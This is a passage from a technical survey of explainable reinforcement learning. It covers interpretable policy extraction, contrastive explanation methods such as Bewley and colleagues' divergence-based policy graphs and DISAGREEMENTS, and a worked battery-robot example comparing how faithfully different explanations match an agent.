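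Their method, CUSTARD, changes the decision process and leaves the learning algorithm largely intact. The agent starts each step of the task with only the range of every feature. It can take an ordinary action, or it can incur a small penalty to test whether a feature is above some value, which narrows the range. The policy network's input contains only these ranges, not the feature values, so each test corresponds to an internal node of a decision tree and each ordinary action to a leaf. A program writes out the tree by following both outcomes of every test. The tree matches the network's policy exactly, so anything proved about the tree also holds for the network.

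The penalty for questions encourages small trees. In a seven-item version of PrereqWorld, the production task that Topin and Veloso used for their graphs, CUSTARD and VIPER earned about the same reward, but CUSTARD's trees averaged about 4 levels deep and VIPER's about 6. In a driving task with potholes, the best version of CUSTARD, which used a table of remembered cases instead of a neural network, averaged 49.2 out of a possible 50, against 46.3 for VIPER. With a neural network, CUSTARD scored 46.9 or 45.4, so the comparison does not show that training a network this way beats copying one. The driving task has only one feature, and Topin and colleagues designed it so that pruning the best large tree would not give the best small one.

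Other researchers train trees more directly. Saulières describes a 2019 method by Silva and colleagues that starts with soft branches, which a learning algorithm can adjust gradually, and then hardens them into ordinary comparisons. Hardening can change the policy, so the final tree may differ slightly from the trained one, much as a surrogate differs from the original policy. The trees that König and colleagues repaired avoid this problem because their branches are hard throughout training.

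*Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the network with weighted rules. Each action has about ten rules of the form "if these conditions hold, add this number", and the sum is the action's estimated value $Q$. The agent takes the action with the highest sum. In Mountain Car, one rule subtracts 28.2 from the value of pushing right when the car is moving left or standing still. Another adds 5.6 to the value of not accelerating when the car is on the left slope and moving right fast. Both rules fit the back-and-forth strategy that the CAPS graph showed for this task.

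The rules matched standard methods in most of seven small tasks, including Mountain Car, where they averaged −147.7 against −147.5 for a DQN. They did badly in Taxi, where the agent must collect and deliver passengers. They scored −21.5 there, against 3.3 for the DQN and 10.6 for a simple table of values. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed number of rules.

A rule read on its own can also mislead, because the agent adds up the weights of all the rules that match. In Blackjack, a player with 20 points facing a dealer's 9 matches one rule that adds 0.349 to the value of standing and another that subtracts 0.538. Yang and colleagues interpret the second rule as advice to take another card, a terrible move with most hands of 20. But the agent compares the total for standing with the total for taking a card, so the second rule alone doesn't show which it would choose.

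## Explaining an agent by what sets it apart from another

Contrastive explanations start from the difference between two agents. A developer who has just retrained a delivery robot, for example, usually knows how the old version behaved and wants to know what the new one does differently. Comparing decision trees extracted from each version works poorly, because two trees with quite different branches can describe almost the same policy. Policy graphs are also hard to compare if their abstract states don't match.

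### Why this rather than that

The argument for this approach comes from the philosophy of explanation. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, credits the earliest version to Garfinkel, who told a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that banks were where the money was. Sutton had explained why he robbed banks rather than something else, while the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. Both questions concern the same fact, but they need different answers because they contrast it with different alternatives.

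Van Fraassen made the set of alternatives part of the question, and Hesslow used the same idea to explain how people select causes. Suppose a barn burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The fire also needed oxygen and dry hay, but other barns have those and don't burn, so only the cigarette explains why this one burned and the others didn't.

Lipton's Difference Condition is the best-known form of the rule. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite "a causal difference between P and not-Q", meaning a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Miller's example is a program that labels a picture as a crow. Someone who asks why it is not a magpie already knows that it is a bird, so a good answer mentions the magpie's white colouring rather than the beak and feathers.

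Temple objected that "why P rather than Q?" is an ordinary question about a combined fact, "why P and not Q?". Lipton replied that the combined question is much harder to answer, because it requires a full explanation of P and another of why Q didn't happen, whereas the contrastive question requires only what differs between them. For a complicated agent, having less to explain is the main practical attraction of contrast.

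The contrast can take several forms. A person might ask why a robot took the ramp rather than the corridor, why one robot takes the ramp while another takes the corridor, or why a robot took the ramp last week but the corridor today.

### From guessing the policy to a divergence

*Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2022) addresses the comparisons between robots and between weeks. The researchers group states to bring out differences in behaviour, reasoning that a shared description of several behaviours helps explain them to the extent that it keeps the information about how they differ and drops the rest.

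Their method needs only records of the form $(i, s, s')$, each of which means that policy number $i$ led from state $s$ to state $s'$. The policies may belong to different agents or be successive versions of one agent during training. Given any division of the states into abstract states, the method counts the moves between each pair:

$$N_{i,x,x'} = \text{number of records } (i,s,s') \text{ with } s \in x \text{ and } s' \in x'$$

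Dividing these counts by the total for policy $i$ gives $J_i(x,x')$, the probability that a randomly chosen move of that policy goes from $x$ to $x'$. Dividing them by the number of moves that start in $x$ gives the probability of each next abstract state, which the arrows of a policy graph show.

To see which division is best, imagine a guessing game. Someone picks a policy, with probability $\rho_i$ for policy $i$, draws one of its moves at random and reveals only the two abstract states. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the move came from policy $i$ is

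$$\Pr(i \mid x,x') = \frac{\rho_i\, J_i(x,x')}{\sum_j \rho_j\, J_j(x,x')}$$

If the abstract states capture how the policies differ, this probability tends to be high for the right policy. Bewley and colleagues therefore take its logarithm and average it over all policies and moves. The logarithm splits the fraction into separate terms, and the average becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \Pr(i \mid x,x')\big] = \underbrace{H\Big(\sum_i \rho_i J_i\Big) - \sum_i \rho_i H(J_i)}_{\text{Jensen-Shannon divergence}} - H(\rho)$$

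Here $H$ is entropy, which is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the entropy of all the policies' moves mixed together, minus the average entropy of each policy's own moves. It is zero if the policies make the same moves equally often. The last term depends only on the weights $\rho_i$, which the user chooses, so the best abstract states for the guessing game are those that maximise the divergence.

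One delivery robot always uses the corridor and reaches the depot. Another prefers the ramp and slides into the ditch on 8% of its trips. If the depot and the ditch belong to one abstract state, the robots look identical and the divergence is zero. If they are separate states and the robots have equal weights, the mixed moves end in the ditch 4% of the time and have an entropy of 0.242 bits. The robots' own entropies are 0 and 0.402 bits, which average 0.201, so the divergence is 0.242 − 0.201 = 0.041 bits. The maximum for two equally weighted policies is 1 bit.

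### Splitting states, then splitting time

Dividing an abstract state never lowers the divergence, so maximising it alone would eventually give every state a group of its own. Bewley and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for each extra abstract state. They also divide training into time windows, because a learning agent may have hundreds of successive policies with only a few recorded moves each, too few for separate graphs. With $m$ abstract states and $n$ windows, the quantity to maximise is

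$$\text{JSD} - \alpha(m-1) - \beta(n-1)$$

where JSD is now the divergence between windows. Larger values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give a simpler summary. The algorithm looks for a good solution one cut at a time:

1. Start with one abstract state that covers everything.
2. Try cutting each abstract state in two at each candidate value of each feature.
3. Make the cut that raises the divergence most, as long as the increase is larger than $\alpha$, and repeat until no cut qualifies.
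4. Keep these abstract states and treat the whole training period as one window.
5. Cut the windows in the same way until no cut raises the divergence by more than $\beta$, or until any further cut would make a window too short.

Each abstract state is a box, as in a decision tree, so a person can describe it by a few limits on its features. Like Topin and Veloso's algorithm, this one can miss cuts that are useful only in combination.

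Bewley and colleagues prove that the gain from cutting a time window is the window's weight multiplied by the divergence between its two parts. The algorithm therefore cuts long windows at the points where behaviour before and after differs most.

### A maze with two walls

In the first experiment, an agent learned to move a marker through a square maze to a goal in the top right corner. The maze had two horizontal walls, at heights 3 and 7, and an area just below the goal that carried a penalty. The agent updated its policy only between episodes, so the policy stayed fixed within each of the 750 episodes.

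The method produced 12 abstract states and 10 time windows. The first and third cuts fell exactly on the two walls, although the method had no information about where the walls were. The agent's ability to get past the walls varied between episodes, even though the walls were the same in every episode. Another abstract state covered the spot by the upper wall where the agent had to learn a sharp right turn.

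The boundaries between windows lined up with jumps and changes of direction in the agent's reward over time. This is encouraging, because the method doesn't use rewards.

Bewley and colleagues then compared the graphs for the third and the last window. The last graph had fewer arrows, and more of them pointed towards the goal. Moves into corners and dead ends had become rarer. Charts of all 10 windows also showed temporary setbacks that a comparison of the first and last policies would miss. For two separate periods, the agent kept getting stuck in the bottom left corner, and in the sixth window it often got stuck below the upper wall.

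### Learning to land

The second experiment used a version of Lunar Lander with continuous thrust. The agent acted at random for the first 250 episodes and learned for the next 250. The method found 12 abstract states and 6 windows, and all five boundaries between windows fell after learning had begun and before the agent's reward settled at about 150. A method that treated noise as change could easily have placed a boundary in the first half, because random behaviour varies a lot from one episode to the next.

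Eight of the 11 cuts between abstract states concerned horizontal position or speed. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the vertical motion changed less during training because gravity largely determines it. Some of the cuts may also reflect chance variation between episodes rather than learning, because in both experiments they chose the abstract states by comparing single episodes, before forming any longer windows. A craft with an unchanged policy may drift left in one episode and right in the next, and a cut down the middle separates those two episodes well. Repeating the analysis with initial windows of, say, 20 episodes would help settle this.

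Bewley and colleagues labelled each abstract state in words, then used the six graphs to describe how the agent's approach from the left changed. At first the craft moved left while tilting too far. Later it drifted left more slowly, then briefly stopped approaching from that side, and finally the agent learned to land from there along a curved path. To illustrate each window, they chose the episode whose moves were most typical of it.

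The same probabilities can also explain a single episode by showing which period of training it resembles. In one successful landing late in training, the moves up to step 164 fitted the second training window best. The craft then touched down, which ruled out the second window and left the sixth, the correct one. Hovering for longer would have ruled out the sixth instead, so whether the agent touched down or kept hovering distinguished the two periods at that moment.

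Bewley and colleagues did not test any of these explanations on users or compare the method with another way of explaining agents. They compared it only with cuts at random places, on artificial random walks. The algorithm's cuts always gave a higher divergence, but that is what it is designed to maximise. They argue that working out the story of the lander would normally take a laborious review of the training history, but nobody carried out such a review to check the story.

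### How it differs from the other kinds of explanation

The method draws policy graphs, but it groups states for a different purpose than the earlier methods do. The table compares four ways of drawing a graph.

| Graph | Moves it includes | How it groups states |
|---|---|---|
| Topin and Veloso's abstract policy graph | Those that one finished policy would make | By action, then by features that affect the value |
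| CAPS | Those of one policy | Into clusters that keep values accurate and actions consistent |
| Davoodi and Komeili's environment graph | All moves in the log, pooled | By distance between states |
| Bewley and colleagues' graphs | All moves, labelled by policy | By where the policies' moves diverge |

The labels make comparison possible, and Bewley and colleagues describe theirs as the first abstract transition model for several policies or a changing one.

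The method doesn't use actions, but it can still detect some changes in policy when one agent learns in an unchanging environment. The transition function stays the same, so if the agent starts going somewhere new from a given state, its policy must have changed. If one robot works on a dry ramp and another on a wet one, though, their graphs will differ even if the robots have the same policy. And two policies that take different actions with the same effects will look identical.

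The algorithm doesn't use rewards either, so the divergence reflects how often policies differ, not how much the difference matters. A robot that always passes a pillar on the left and one that always passes it on the right can differ by the full 1 bit, although neither side is better. The robot that ends up in the ditch on 8% of its trips differs from the safe one by only 0.041 bits, which is below the $\alpha$ of 0.05 used in both experiments. The algorithm would therefore not separate the ditch from the depot, and the explanation would leave out the difference that a supervisor most needs to know about. VIPER's weights are designed to avoid this kind of mistake, since they depend on how much reward a wrong action could lose.

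Comparing policies this way doesn't reveal traits they all share. If every version of a robot drives over the same loose cable equally often, those moves add nothing to the divergence. A developer who compares ten versions of a dangerous agent may get a clear account of how they differ without learning that they are all dangerous. Bewley and colleagues suggest starting the algorithm with regions of interest already marked, such as goals and penalty areas, and adding actions and rewards to the state. Marking the cable in advance would solve the problem in the robot example, but someone would have to know about the cable already.

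The method also doesn't identify causes. A cut at a certain height means that the policies differ there, but not that the height led any of them to act as it did. Lipton's condition, part of the theory behind the method, requires a causal difference, while the graphs show a difference in behaviour, which is the thing to be explained. They help a person ask a precise question, such as why the agent stopped approaching from the left, but don't answer it. The graphs also contain no rule for choosing actions, so nobody can run them as an agent or use them for the kind of proof that an extracted policy allows.

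Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2024) use a similar name in *Contrastive Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning*, but their method aims to make agents learn faster, not to explain how they differ. It groups states that occur close together in time into the same abstract state. "Contrastive" refers to the training technique that gives such states similar representations.

A more recent approach considers actions again. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) observe an agent and learn logical rules for when it takes each action. They then measure how much two sets of rules, from two stages of training or from two agents, differ in form and in meaning. This can detect a change of strategy that leaves the total reward the same. They applied the measures to a road junction, a team of warehouse robots and a game between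 opponents, and report that the measures revealed coordination and specialisation between agents. However, the rules only approximate the policies, and the measures miss any difference that the human-supplied predicates can't express.

### Comparing the agent's plan with the user's

Someone puzzled by a single agent may have no second agent to compare it with, only an idea of what it should have done. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) turn that idea into a policy, which they call the foil. Their example is an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user might ask why it goes up and then right, rather than right until it hits a wall and then up.

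The method does not simply force the agent to follow the user's route. It adds a bonus to the agent's own action values:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

Here $Q_t$ holds the agent's learned values, and $Q_I$ gives a bonus to the actions in the user's question. The bonus fades with distance from the present state, so the foil follows the user's actions at first and gradually returns to the agent's usual behaviour. A transition model then simulates both policies, and classifiers translate the results into terms such as "next to the monster" or "in the forest". The explanation lists the consequences that differ.

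The formula for the bonus seems to have a sign error. It multiplies several positive factors by the immediate reward of the user's action minus that of the agent's action. When the user's action earns less, which is when a bonus is most needed, the result is negative and discourages that action. Swapping the two rewards would correct the sign, but the bonus would still be zero if both actions earned the same immediate reward and differed only in what came later.

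A list of the differences can include only the consequences unique to the agent's policy, or those unique to either policy. If the agent goes up first to avoid the monster, meeting the monster is a consequence of the user's route alone, so the first kind of list omits the reason for the agent's choice.

Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid and asked which helped them more. People preferred explanations of the whole policy to explanations of one action, and ample information to little. The preference for ample information is in tension with the idea that contrast is valuable because it shortens explanations. However, the survey measured only what people liked, and the grid was so simple that an explanation of a single action may have seemed trivial.

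*TalkToAgent* (2025) makes it easier to specify the alternative. A language model turns the user's description into code for a new policy, such as a controller that switches between two settings, and a simulation compares the outcomes. The user can then compare the agent with a completely different strategy, provided the code does what the user had in mind.

### Showing where two agents disagree

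In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) use short video clips to compare two agents. An earlier method, HIGHLIGHTS, summarizes each agent separately, using the moments when its choice of action matters most. Two good agents often face the same critical moments and handle them the same way, so their summaries may look alike even if the agents behave differently elsewhere.

Amitai and Amir's algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, runs two agents together, with one leading. At every state, the algorithm checks what the other agent would do. When they disagree, the second agent follows its own policy for a few steps while the algorithm records where it ends up. The simulator then rewinds to the point of disagreement, and the second agent follows the leader again. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which parts of the environment both visit.

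This produces far more disagreements than anyone could watch, so the algorithm has to rank them. The size of the disagreement at the moment itself is a poor guide. Two cars may each rate the other's way of overtaking as terrible and still end up in the same place a few seconds later. Amitai and Amir therefore compare where the agents are after $h$ steps:

$$\text{importance} = \big|V(s^L_{h}) - V(s^D_{h})\big|, \qquad V(s) = V^L(s) + V^D(s)$$

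The states $s^L_h$ and $s^D_h$ are those that the leader and the other agent have reached. The value of each state is the sum of both agents' estimates, after rescaling to between 0 and 1. The summary consists of the five most important disagreements that don't overlap too much. In Amitai and Amir's user study, these clips helped people pick the better of two agents.

Unlike Bewley and colleagues' method, this one accounts for how much a difference matters. It also requires more, since it uses both agents' action values and a simulator that can be rewound. The clips show particular cases, so viewers have to generalise from them.

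The measure works best when one agent is simply better than the other. Suppose that a fast car and a cautious car disagree, and each ends up in a state that it rates at 0.9 and the other rates at 0.2. The two ratings add up to 1.1 for each state, so the disagreement gets an importance of zero, even though it shows clearly how the cars differ. Amitai and Amir themselves give the choice between a faster and a safer car as a reason for comparing agents.

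*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) collects the situations in which two policies choose different actions, filters out those caused by a difference in ability, and uses the rest to identify the conditions that each agent prefers to end up in. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) applies the split-path idea to a single agent, showing what followed from its action next to what would have followed from another. It can also break down each action's expected reward by source, which gives some indication of why the agent chose as it did.

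### Changing the environment until the surprise disappears

An agent may also surprise people because they are wrong about its environment. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022) look for the mistake by changing a model of the environment until the agent does what the person expected. For example, an observer expects a taxi to drive straight to its passenger, but it goes somewhere else first. The program removes the walls from the model and retrains the taxi, which still makes the detour, so the walls are not the reason. Then the program removes the need for fuel and retrains the taxi again. This time the taxi drives straight to the passenger, so the explanation is that it had to refuel.

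The possible changes include ignoring a feature of the state, dropping a condition for taking an action, and treating an action's most likely outcome as certain. The program searches for the smallest set of changes that produces the expected behaviour. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of possible changes, and testing each combination requires training an agent. Finkelstein and colleagues save time by starting from the policy already learned and by testing changes in groups. If removing every wall doesn't change the taxi's behaviour, the program doesn't try removing them one at a time.

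They tested the method in 12 environments, two of them with several agents, and limited explanations to three changes. They measured success by the share of states in which the retrained agent acted as the observer expected. A full search scored highest, but in one environment it took more than seven times as long as the fastest version. The fastest version scored at least 84% in every single-agent environment.

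This method comes closest of the contrastive methods to meeting Lipton's condition, because it identifies a feature of the environment and shows by experiment that the behaviour changes without it. However, the tests favoured the method. No people took part, and the observers' expectations were optimal plans for an incomplete or inaccurate model of the environment, which is the kind of mistake the search can correct. A real observer may be wrong about the agent's goal, or may expect the right behaviour from an agent that is badly trained. In those cases the search may find nothing, or find a change that produces the expected behaviour for an unrelated reason.

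*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) keeps the rules the same and generates a state in which the agent would have taken the action the user expected, so the user can see what would have had to be different. The method works on an existing agent without retraining.

### When a contrast costs more than it saves

A contrastive explanation is shorter only because it relies on something the reader already knows, and recalling that takes effort. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) measured this tradeoff. Participants memorised a simple policy that a player called Alice followed to move through a maze, then used decision trees to predict another agent's moves. Some trees gave the agent's action in every leaf. In the contrastive trees, some leaves showed only that the agent would do the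 same as Alice.

The contrastive trees never did significantly better, even when they had about half as many leaves. When both trees were large, or the complete one was smaller, people answered faster with the complete tree. They also found small complete trees easier to use. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% and did not differ significantly between the two kinds of tree.

The results come from 51 people, after 36 others were excluded for failing the practice questions. The largest trees had only 10 leaves, and Narayanan and colleagues expect contrast to do better against a complete explanation that is too large to follow. Alice's policy was also new to the participants, whereas a developer may know the old version of a robot very well. Finally, the participants had to predict what one agent would do, and knowing the difference between two agents helps only indirectly with that. The people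 who benefited from Amitai and Amir's clips had to choose between two agents instead.

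## One agent explained in four ways

Researchers have tested the four kinds of explanation on different agents and with different measures, so their results are hard to compare. A robot with six states, invented for this comparison, is small enough to explain in all four ways by hand.

The robot drives along a corridor through positions 1, 2 and 3 to the goal. Its battery is either ok or low, and it starts at position 1 with an ok battery. Driving forward on an ok battery moves the robot one place along the corridor and leaves the battery low half the time. Driving forward on a low battery strands the robot and ends the run. Charging takes one step and makes the battery ok again. The robot loses 1 point for each step, or 10 if the step strands it. Under the trained policy, the robot charges when its battery is low and otherwise drives forward.

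The table shows the expected number of steps the robot needs from each state. From position 2 with an ok battery, for example, it needs one step to reach position 3, then one more if the battery is still ok or two if it is low, which averages $1 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2.5$.

| Position | Battery ok | Battery low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |

A run takes three, four or five steps, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The robot drives forward once from each position and charges on average once per run, so the battery is ok on 75% of its steps. It never has a low battery at position 1.

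### A graph with the right average and the wrong runs

A policy graph with one node for each visited state would describe this robot exactly. A larger agent has too many states for that, so suppose that the graph has only two nodes, "ok" and "low", plus an end. A third of the moves from "ok" lead back to "ok", a third lead to "low" and a third end the run. Every move from "low" leads to "ok". The expected length $L$ of a run is then

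$$L = 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}L + \tfrac{1}{3}(1 + L)$$

which gives $L = 4$, the correct answer. But the graph also gives a probability of 1/3 to finishing at the first step, which is impossible. In total, 69% of its probability falls on run lengths that never occur.

The graph gives the correct average run length, but that is no evidence that the graph is accurate. Its probabilities are averages over the states the robot visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Any grouping built this way reproduces the average number of steps spent in each group, and therefore the average run length, however badly it mixes the states. Checking each node separately is a better test. According to the graph, the robot needs four more steps from any ok state, but the true average over those states is 2.5.

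Topin and Veloso's algorithm would do slightly better. Their rule sets the threshold at 1 here, because charging an ok battery wastes one step. If three yes-or-no features describe the position, the feature "at position 3" has a score of $(3.25 - 1)\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3}} \approx 1.06$ among the ok states, just above the threshold. "At position 1" has the same score, so the algorithm would separate either position 1 or position 3 from the other two positions and then stop. Either way, the new graph still assigns a 25% probability to finishing in two steps.

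### Two features and several answers

Feature attributions for this robot depend on what they explain and on how much weight each state gets. The table shows the Shapley values at the starting state.

| What the values explain | Weight of each state | Battery | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of driving forward | Equal | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probability of driving forward | By number of visits | 0.125 | 0.125 |
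| Steps left | Equal | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Steps left | By number of visits | −0.03 | +1.47 |

The robot drives forward in three of the six states, so with the states weighted equally, the probability of driving forward is 0.5 when neither feature is known. Learning that the battery is ok raises it to 1, while learning the position changes nothing. The battery therefore gets all the credit for the action, which matches the policy.

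The number of steps left averages 3 over the six states and is 4 in the starting state. Position 1 adds 1.5 steps to the average, and the ok battery subtracts 0.5. The two explanations rank the features differently, and both are correct, because the battery determines what the robot does next and its position largely determines how long it still needs.

Beechey and Şimşek instead sample states in proportion to how often the agent visits them. With these weights, the position gets as much credit for the action as the battery does, even though the policy ignores the position. This happens because the robot never has a low battery at position 1, so its position there is enough to predict that it will drive forward. As with the road signs in the self-driving car example, the values don't show which sensor the policy relies on.

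Beechey and colleagues also explain outcomes, which shows why the battery reading matters. Suppose the robot is at position 2 with a low battery but cannot read the battery. With equal weights, it would drive forward half the time, for an expected loss of $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 3.5 = 6.75$ points. Reading the battery reduces this loss to 3.5 points, so the reading is worth 3.25 points and the position is worth nothing.

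### Danger according to three logs

Davoodi and Komeili's direction of risk starts from a log of moves and not from the policy. A state counts as risky if it is fatal or if every recorded way out of it leads to a risky state. If stranding is a state of its own, three logs of the same corridor give three different results:

- The trained robot's own log contains no stranding, so no state is risky and there is no direction of risk.
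- A second, careless robot never charges. In its log, every move from a low battery leads to stranding, so the low-battery states at positions 2 and 3 count as doomed. From the starting state, the direction of risk points towards a low battery.
- If the two logs are pooled, the low-battery states have a recorded way out, because the first robot charged there. Only stranding itself is still risky.

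Davoodi and Komeili define a doomed state as one from which no *known* policy escapes, so each result follows their definition. But the labels depend on which robots supplied the log, and the robot being examined may not be one of them. The careless robot's log gives a false alarm for the trained robot, which a low battery delays by only one step. The pooled log labels a low battery as safe, although the careless robot gets stranded every time its battery is low. The graph still shows that stranding is one move away.

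Adding the trained robot's log therefore removes a warning that was correct for the careless robot, so more data doesn't always make the labels more accurate. Davoodi and Komeili's formula for intensive-care patients, which counts how often each move occurred, would change the result less abruptly, because the risk would depend on how many runs of each robot the log contains.

### One split, and what it can prove

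A decision tree with only one split copies the trained policy exactly. If the battery is low, the robot charges, and otherwise it drives forward. The tree also makes the proof of safety very short, because the robot can get stranded only by driving forward on a low battery, which the tree rules out. The proof covers all six states, including a low battery at position 1, which appears in none of the robot's logs.

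The tree is the clearest account of what the robot does, but it contains no information about what happens next. The tree alone is not enough to work out how long a run takes or how often the robot has to charge.

The example also shows how VIPER's weights work. An unnecessary charge costs one extra step, so every ok state has a weight of 1. Driving forward on a low battery costs 10 points instead of 3.5 at position 2, and instead of 2 at position 3, so these states have weights of 6.5 and 8. In the first round, the network's own runs supply the data, and 25% of the recorded states have a low battery. After weighting, their share is

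$$\frac{0.5 \times 6.5 + 0.5 \times 8}{3 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 6.5 + 0.5 \times 8} \approx 71\%$$

This weighting makes no difference to a tree with one split, which is already perfect. But a tree with no splits would have to choose a single action for every state. From the unweighted data it would learn to always drive forward, which matches the robot on 75% of its steps but often strands it. From the weighted data it would learn to always charge, which matches on 25% of the steps. The robot would then never get stranded, but it would also never leave position 1. VIPER's later rounds would expose this problem because they record what the tree itself does.

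### The contrast with the careless robot

The careless robot reaches the goal in only a quarter of its runs. To compare it with the trained robot, Bewley and colleagues' method looks for the split that best separates their moves. When a run finishes, their method records a move to a single extra state that stands for the end. With equal weights for the two robots, the possible first splits give these divergences:

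| Split | Divergence in bits |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| Between positions 1 and 2 | 0.07 |
| Between positions 2 and 3 | 0.17 |
| Between ok and low battery | 0.30 |

The algorithm would split on the battery and then stop, since keeping all six states separate gives only 0.31 bits. In the resulting graphs, the trained robot always goes from "low" to "ok" and the careless robot always goes from "low" to the end. This is exactly where the two policies differ, as they are identical whenever the battery is ok.

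However, the graphs don't show whether the careless robot's runs end well or badly, because reaching the goal and stranding lead to the same end state. Most of the visible difference between these robots is in how their runs end, so giving each outcome its own end state would raise the divergence before any split from 0.02 to 0.18 bits.

### One grouping cannot be best at everything

The tree and the contrast both single out the battery, but a forecast of how many steps the robot has left depends mainly on its position. Across the states the robot visits, splitting on the battery accounts for less than 1% of the variance in the number of steps left, while splitting between positions 2 and 3 accounts for 71%.

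*TripleTree* (Bewley and Lawry, 2020) is designed to serve several purposes with one tree. Each leaf holds a predicted action, a predicted value and a predicted change in the state, along with the probabilities of moving to other leaves. The algorithm scores each possible split by a weighted sum of the improvements in the three predictions, and the user chooses the weights.

They tested this on a car that drives along a straight road with a wall at each end, using four reward functions and trees of up to 200 leaves. In every case, each kind of error was lowest when they grew the tree for that prediction alone. Weighting the three predictions equally was a good compromise. The errors for actions and state changes fell more slowly but ended up almost as low, while the error for values stayed further above that of a tree grown for values alone. Bewley and Lawry explain that the value often varied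 within regions where the car's action and movement did not, so splits used to predict value left fewer for the other two predictions.

The tree chosen for a Lunar Lander agent was a compromise, with 450 leaves and errors well above zero. It still showed that the agent received more reward when it approached from the left, even though the task is symmetrical. The craft returned smoothly to upright when tilted one way but tended to overshoot when tilted the other way.

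### What counts as a faithful explanation

The same competition affects how researchers judge explanations. An explanation is faithful if it agrees with the agent, but researchers can measure agreement in at least four ways: whether the explanation gives the right actions, predicts what happens several steps ahead, earns or implies the right reward, and preserves the differences between agents. The table applies these four measures to two graphs of the trained robot, one that groups states by battery and one that groups them by position.

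| Measure | Grouped by battery | Grouped by position |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on which the most likely action is correct | 100% | 75% |
| Probability given to run lengths that never occur | 69% | 11% |
| Average cost of a run (true value 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Share of the full divergence from the careless robot | 96% | 77% |

The battery graph is better by two measures and much worse by a third. The average cost doesn't distinguish between the graphs, for the reason given above.

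Topin and Veloso tested their graphs by predicting later actions, but such a test can miss a fault if it covers only the actions of unfinished runs. For the third step of a run, the battery graph predicts that a robot still on its way drives forward with probability 80%, close to the true 75%. The graph's worst error is its prediction that 44% of runs have already finished by then, when none have.

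An explanation that covers several parts of an agent may also need a separate score for each part. Shefin and colleagues scored their graphs separately for the action, the choice between the task policy and the safety policy, the estimated risk and the estimated reward. For one agent, the graph's predictions of which policy would act were correct 59.2% of the time, and its risk estimates had a normalised error of 33.2%.

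### Agreement and reward

Copied policies show most clearly that a policy can match more of the original's actions and still earn less reward. Suppose we have two poor copies of the trained robot's policy. The first always drives forward. It agrees with the original on 75% of the original's steps and loses an average of 9.25 points per run. The second charges when the battery is low, but chooses at random between charging and driving when the battery is ok. It agrees on only 62.5% of the steps, yet it loses 7 points per run and never gets stranded. The copy that agrees more often performs worse, as in Bastani and colleagues' row of states.

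Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, found the same thing with trained networks. They recorded 1,000 episodes of each agent and fitted three kinds of simple model to its actions. For a DQN agent in Lunar Lander, a decision tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return. Logistic regression, which scores each action by adding up weighted features, agreed in 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% of the network's return.

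Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That makes sense if the aim is to replace the network. But a copy that gets twice the network's return is also a warning sign for a developer who wants to understand the network, because the copy evidently avoids mistakes that the network makes, and those mistakes may be what the developer is looking for. Percentages of the original agent's return are also hard to interpret when that agent is weak, as this one was.

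*Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) raises a related objection to extraction methods that, like VIPER, weight mistakes by lost reward. These methods favour a copy that earns high reward but don't explicitly require it to act like the original agent, so the explanation may not match the agent's behaviour.

High agreement can be just as uninformative. In two Atari games, Qian and colleagues' A2C agent took the same action at every step. Any model that learned this action matched the agent perfectly, so Qian and colleagues rightly disregarded these results. An agreement score should therefore be compared with a baseline, such as the score for always choosing the agent's most common action. For the trained robot, that baseline is 75%.

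Feature-based explanations need a different test, since they don't produce actions. The removal test that Cheng and colleagues describe also works in reverse, because removing features the explanation did not mark as critical should make little difference. If the robot's battery reading is stuck at "ok", the average penalty per run rises from 4 to 9.25 points. If the position reading fails, nothing changes. This confirms the attribution for the action. But the test has to match what the explanation is about. The attribution for steps left ranks position first, so it would fail this test even though it is correct.

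### Identical behaviour, different explanations

If these measures use only states from the agent's ordinary runs, they all miss differences that appear only in other states. Suppose that a copy of the trained policy always drives forward at position 1 and otherwise does what the original does. In ordinary runs the robot never has a low battery at position 1, so the copy produces the same runs and gets perfect scores for actions, prediction, reward and divergence. But if someone starts the robot at position 1 with a low battery, it charges under the original policy and gets stranded under the copy.

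Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, showed that this happens with real networks. They trained 100 networks, differing only in their random starting points, to imitate the same optimal policy for a taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They then used a model checker, a program that works out every state a system can reach and with what probability, to build the full Markov chain for each network. Eighty-two of the chains were identical, so no observer of the five-job task could tell those networks apart.

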